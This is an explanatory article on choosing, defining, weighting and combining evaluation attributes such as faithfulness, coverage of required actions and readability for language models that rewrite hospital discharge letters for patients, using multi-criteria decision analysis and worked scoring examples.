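Suppose a hospital wants a language model to rewrite discharge letters for patients. The original letters describe what happened in hospital and what should happen next, usually in language meant for other doctors. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, a study of 50 such documents, the originals averaged 1,520 words and typically called for an eleventh-grade reading level. The hospital has two systems to choose from and six candidate attributes:

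- faithfulness to the original letter
- coverage of required actions, such as taking a medicine or booking a blood test
- readability
- empathy
- word overlap with a reference version written by a clinician
- patients' overall preference

### What a set of attributes needs

In 1976 the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out five requirements for a set.

| Requirement | What it demands | How a set for discharge letters could fail |
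|---|---|---|
| Complete | The set covers everything important to the decision | It scores only faithfulness, so a version that leaves out a new medicine can get full marks |
| Operational | People can obtain the scores and use them to decide | It includes patients' health in five years, but the hospital has to choose this month |
| Decomposable | People can judge the attributes a few at a time | Nobody can say what readability is worth without knowing the other scores |
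| Nonredundant | No concern counts twice | It includes both "faithful" and "free of hallucination" |
| Minimal | The set is as small as the decision allows | It has 30 attributes, most of which could not affect the choice |

Completeness and minimality conflict, because almost any extra attribute covers something new. In a case from Bell, Keeney and Raiffa's *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (1977), consultants comparing nine possible sites for a nuclear power plant started with about 30 objectives and ended with six attributes. They dropped an objective if its effect was tiny compared with the others, if it hardly varied between sites, or if a serious effect was very unlikely. Harm to fish, for example, would cost at most $500,000 a year in lost revenue, while the plant would cost $200 million to $300 million a year. They still kept the loss of salmon as a separate attribute because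 its importance was not only financial.

Dropping attributes that hardly vary between options is riskier for language models than for building sites, which stay where they are. The hospital should keep checking safety even if both of its systems are equally safe today, because a developer may update one of them next month.

### Testing the six candidates

**Faithfulness** is pertinent because a patient may act on a false statement, and it is measurable because an assessor can compare each statement with the original letter. But its definition needs to be revised, because a good rewrite explains things that the letter doesn't, such as that warfarin helps to prevent blood clots, and a strict assessor would count that as an invention.

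*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, suggests that this can matter a lot. Its automatic method found hallucinations in 40.6% of plain-language summaries by human experts and 9.6% of scientific summaries by models. The two groups came from different datasets, so we can't conclude that people invent more than models do. The researchers think much of the gap came from context that the experts had added for lay readers. The hospital could therefore require every statement about the patient to be supported by the letter, and any general explanation to be medically correct.

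**Coverage of required actions** passes all three tests once someone has listed the actions. This is easy when a letter has a section for them, like the "plan and requested actions" section that the system described in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* drafts at five London hospitals. A clinician can turn such a section into a checklist, and a model judge can look for each item in the rewrite. If the rewrite mentions a medicine but gives the wrong dose, the hospital should count the action as covered and the dose as unfaithful, so that one mistake lowers only one score.

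**Readability** is relevant, but the usual measures don't test whether patients understand. The study of 50 discharge summaries found that a model rewrote them at a sixth- or seventh-grade level, and *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* reports large improvements on three readability formulas. Such formulas are mostly based on the length of words and sentences, so "Stop the drug if your INR is high" can score well even though it is useless to someone who has never heard of INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. The second study also asked 12 medical experts whether patients would understand the text, but the experts already had medical knowledge that patients may lack.

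The hospital could instead have patients read a sample of rewritten letters and answer questions about them. The questions should cover only what the rewrite contains, because an action missing from it would otherwise lower both the readability and coverage scores.

**Empathy** may matter a great deal to someone who has just had bad news, but the word is too vague. When Agarwal and colleagues applied different definitions of digital empathy to the same texts, labels based on one definition poorly predicted labels based on another. The hospital could narrow the attribute to a fault that patients can point to, such as a sentence that blames or needlessly frightens the reader.

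Word overlap is clearly defined and easy to measure, but it isn't pertinent, because using the same words as the clinician's version doesn't in itself make a letter more useful to patients.

Overall preference doesn't belong in the set because it repeats the other attributes. Return on Software's *Choosing the Attributes* gives the example of a computer buyer who scores speed, reliability and noise, and then adds "general impressions", which would almost certainly include the first three. Preference is still useful as a separate check on whether the set is complete. If patients clearly prefer the system with the lower scores, the hospital may have left out an attribute, or the patients may not have noticed an error.

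| Candidate | Decision | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Repair the definition to allow correct explanations | Model judge with the original letter, checked by clinicians on a sample |
| Required actions | Keep | Model judge with a clinician's checklist |
| Readability | Replace the formula with questions about the text | Patients, on a sample |
| Empathy | Narrow to blaming or frightening sentences, and leave out of the total | Patients, on a sample |
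| Word overlap | Drop | None |
| Overall preference | Drop from the set, but collect it as a check | Patients |

### Adding up the scores

The usual way to combine attributes is the additive formula. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, gives it in this form:

total value = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + (w₃ × v₃) + …

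Each *v* is the value of an option's performance on one attribute, and each *w* is that attribute's weight. The weights add up to 1. Value need not be proportional to the raw score. In the guide's example of an emergency call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. For simplicity, suppose the hospital's raw scores already reflect value. These scores are the share of statements that are faithful, the share of required actions covered and the share of questions patients answer correctly.

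| Attribute | Weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Required actions | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.805 | 0.845 |

System B wins because its lead on actions and readability outweighs A's lead on faithfulness.

The formula is valid only if the attributes are *preferentially independent*. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, defines a pair of attributes as preferentially independent if people's preferences between combinations of the two do not depend on the levels of the others. The power plant consultants tested this for cost and salmon by comparing two sites, first assuming that the other four attributes were at their best levels, then at their worst. Both times, they judged that a site costing $20 million a year more than the cheapest one and killing all the salmon in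 a stream of 100,000 was as bad as a site costing $40 million a year more and killing none. The trade-off between cost and salmon therefore did not depend on the other attributes.

The hospital's attributes would probably fail this test. Making a letter easier to read helps the patient if nearly everything in it is true, but may do harm if a third of it is false, because the patient is more likely to understand the false parts and act on them. The practical warning sign in the guide is that a person won't state a preference because "it depends" on another attribute.

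*Incorporating MCDA into HTA*, a paper on deciding which treatments to fund, reports that many applications of the additive formula violate its conditions. But Keeney considers the formula a good approximation in some cases where the conditions don't hold exactly. It could be reasonable for the hospital as long as both systems are highly faithful.

### Double counting

Suppose a manager asks the hospital to add "free of hallucination" with a weight of 0.5, because it matters as much as faithfulness. The assessor checks the same statements against the same letter, so the systems get the same scores as before, 0.95 and 0.85. The weights now add up to 1.5, so the hospital divides each by 1.5 to bring the sum back to 1.

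| Attribute | New weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Free of hallucination | 0.333 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Required actions | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Readability | 0.133 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.847 |

System A now wins because the duplicate raised the effective weight of faithfulness from a half to two-thirds, although nobody has learned anything new about either system. A hospital that believes faithfulness deserves two-thirds of the weight can set it openly, but here the increase came from counting faithfulness twice under different names.

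Real analyses contain the same mistake. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, a review of ways to assess drugs for rare diseases, describes a model that scored clinical effectiveness, health benefits and cost-effectiveness as separate criteria, so a drug that worked well could earn credit three times. In *Adaptation and Evaluation of a Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Model for Lyme Disease*, the researchers admit that they may have inflated the importance of effectiveness by scoring the risk from ticks, the number of cases and the number in which the disease had spread.

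They were reluctant to delete criteria that the people involved considered important, and they suggest setting a weight for each broad category first. The hospital could give truthfulness a total weight of 0.5 and split it equally between the two names, which would return the totals to 0.805 and 0.845. Weighting the broad category first also guards against *splitting bias*, people's tendency to give a concern more total weight when it appears as several items.

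Scores on two attributes can correlate because better models do well on both or because of a judge's halo effect, so correlation alone doesn't show that the attributes are duplicates. To check, the evaluator can imagine holding one fixed and ask whether improving the other would still matter. If every statement in a letter to a patient is already faithful, the patient still gains from learning about a blood test the letter left out, so coverage belongs in the set alongside faithfulness. Adding "free of hallucination" would duplicate faithfulness, because a letter whose statements are all faithful already meets it.

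Narrower attributes can avoid overlap and give developers more information. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, recorded inaccuracies and hallucinations separately in summaries of 100 emergency visits. Separate counts help developers fix a system, because a misreported fact and an invented one may have different causes. Anyone who adds such counts together needs a rule that assigns each error to only one category.

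### Minimum standards

Like HealthBench's points, the additive formula lets a strength make up for any weakness. With the hospital's original weights, a gain of 0.25 in readability cancels a loss of 0.10 in faithfulness. That trade-off might be acceptable if both systems are very faithful, but not if the loss includes dangerous errors.

The hospital can prevent such trades by setting minimum scores before it computes totals. If it requires 0.90 for faithfulness, it rejects B despite B's higher total. If it also requires 0.90 for actions, it rejects A too. That seems right, since A leaves out three in ten of the things patients have to do, and even B leaves out two in ten. The totals alone could not have shown that both should be rejected, because ranking by total always puts one of them first.

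Minimum standards also reduce the problem with independence. Readability can do harm when much of a letter is false, but a high minimum for faithfulness removes most such cases, which makes the additive formula more reasonable for the remaining systems. Faithfulness can still keep its weight in the formula, because differences above the minimum matter. Passing the minimum earns no points, so faithfulness is not counted twice.

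A limit on an average does not rule out the worst errors. A system could average 0.95 by getting one statement in twenty wrong in every letter, or by writing nineteen perfect letters and one that is entirely false. The hospital could therefore add a rule that every letter must meet, such as not changing any dose, and have someone check every dose before the letter goes out.

A minimum can exclude an option that barely misses it but is excellent in other ways. The power plant consultants accepted this risk because minimums saved time in narrowing down an area of about 170,000 square miles. They required, for example, that a site be more than three miles from any town of over 2,500 people. With language models, measurement error also makes it less certain whether a system meets a minimum. If A's faithfulness score is based on 200 independent statements, its margin of error is about three percentage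 points, so a score of 0.91 would not establish that A meets a minimum of 0.90.

An attribute should have a minimum score if falling below it would rule a system out, whatever its other strengths. If people hesitate to rule the system out and ask what they would get in return for the low score, a weight suits the attribute better.

### Where the weights come from

The Government Analysis Function rejects asking people how important each attribute is as an invalid method, because they respond to the attribute's name rather than to how much the options differ on it. Safety sounds vital, so people give it a high weight even if the worst option is almost as safe as the best. In PRISM, participants' stated priorities also did little to predict which answers they rated highly.

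The guide recommends *swing weighting*, in which each attribute's weight reflects how much people value the change from its worst level to its best. The hospital's example shows why the levels matter. Its weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 apply to scales from 0 to 1. Suppose an analyst rescales the scores so that the worse system gets 0 on each attribute and the better one gets 1. System A then scores 1, 0 and 0, and System B scores 0, 1 and 1. With the old weights, both systems total 0.5.

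The tie is a mistake because the weights no longer match the scales. A full step on readability now represents a change of 0.30, while one on faithfulness represents only 0.10.

| | Faithfulness | Required actions | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the full scale | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Difference between A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Weight × difference | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight on the rescaled scores | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

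With the corrected weights, B wins again by 0.64 to 0.36. Readability now has the largest weight, although the hospital still values a one-point gain in faithfulness more than a one-point gain in readability.

To find the weights, the hospital could ask a panel to imagine a system that matches the worse of the two systems on each attribute, and to choose which of the three attributes they would improve first. The panel gives that improvement 100 points and rates the other two relative to it. A panel that shared the hospital's preferences would give readability 100, faithfulness about 83 and actions 50. Dividing each rating by their sum gives the weights in the last row.

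The consultants in the volume by Bell and colleagues began in the same way. They said they would improve cost first. The extra cost of a site ranged up to $40 million a year above the cheapest one, and they noted that another attribute might have come first if this range had been smaller. They then looked for pairs of sites that seemed equally good. For example, they would accept a rise in extra cost from $5 million to $40 million a year to move the plant from a sparsely populated area to an uninhabited one. They calculated the weights from such answers and compared further pairs to check that the results were consistent.

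In that case the consultants answered on behalf of the electricity company. The hospital should ask patients as well as clinicians, because patients know how much effort they will put into reading a difficult letter and clinicians know what happens to people who miss a blood test. It should keep the two sets of weights separate at first. As with a disputed definition, it needs to choose between them only if they favour different systems.

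### One total or a profile?

A total score can hide important differences. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair a model had written. They rated completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5, and the researchers added the three scores.

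| | Physician | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (median) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Correctness (median) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Total out of 15 (median) | 14 | 14 |
| Summaries that both reviewers trusted | 95.5% | 85.3% |

The model's summaries were less complete and more concise, and the equal weights let these differences cancel out, so the two look equally good if one sees only the total. But the reviewers trusted fewer of the model's summaries and rejected nine outright. The study doesn't establish that missing information caused the distrust, but a hospital has good reason to look at the nine rejected summaries before relying on the total.

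A profile, which lists each attribute's score separately, also shows developers what to fix. In the cardiology study that used readability formulas, GPT-4o simplified 20 discharge summaries either all at once or section by section. The experts agreed that the text was correct in 85% of ratings when it was simplified all at once and 80% when it was simplified section by section. They agreed that it was complete in 78% and 92% of ratings, respectively. With 60 ratings for each method, the difference in correctness is three ratings and could easily be chance. The difference in completeness is about eight ratings and is less likely to be. A developer might therefore work section by section and concentrate on checking correctness. An average of the two scores would not show which attribute needed more checking.

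The hospital has to pick one system or neither, and a total score helps if people can see how much it depends on the weights. If the weights for actions and readability stay in a ratio of three to two, A scores higher than B once faithfulness gets more than 64% of the weight. A hospital that would never give faithfulness more than 60% can choose B with some confidence, provided B meets the minimums. If patients and clinicians disagree about whether faithfulness should get more than 64%, it is more honest to report the profile of separate scores than a total. Weights are unnecessary when one system is better on every attribute.

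The guide also warns against using totals to make claims such as "this option has twice the benefit of that one", because the scales often have arbitrary ends. It advises keeping cost out of the total so that decision-makers can see what they would get for the extra money.

### What to record

Other people can check the hospital's choice of attributes only if the hospital writes down how it chose them. Bordes and colleagues provide a questionnaire of 27 questions about an evaluation, covering who made it, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how far its results can be trusted. The questions also cover its purpose, because an evaluation designed for one purpose may be wrong for another. Developers need quick, detailed diagnoses, while someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know about rare but serious failures.

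For the discharge letters, the hospital should also record:

- all six candidates, with the reason for dropping or changing each one
- the final definitions, including how to count an error that could fall under two attributes
- the assessor for each attribute, and how well its scores matched people's on a sample
- the minimum standards, and when the hospital set them
- the weights, who gave them, and the worst and best levels those people had in mind
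- each system's separate scores, with margins of error

The date when the hospital set its minimum standards matters because a hospital that has already seen the scores can choose a limit that its favourite model passes. The list of dropped attributes matters because readers otherwise can't tell whether the hospital rejected empathy for a reason or never thought of it. Separate scores let another hospital, whose patients have more trouble reading, apply its own weights without repeating the evaluation.
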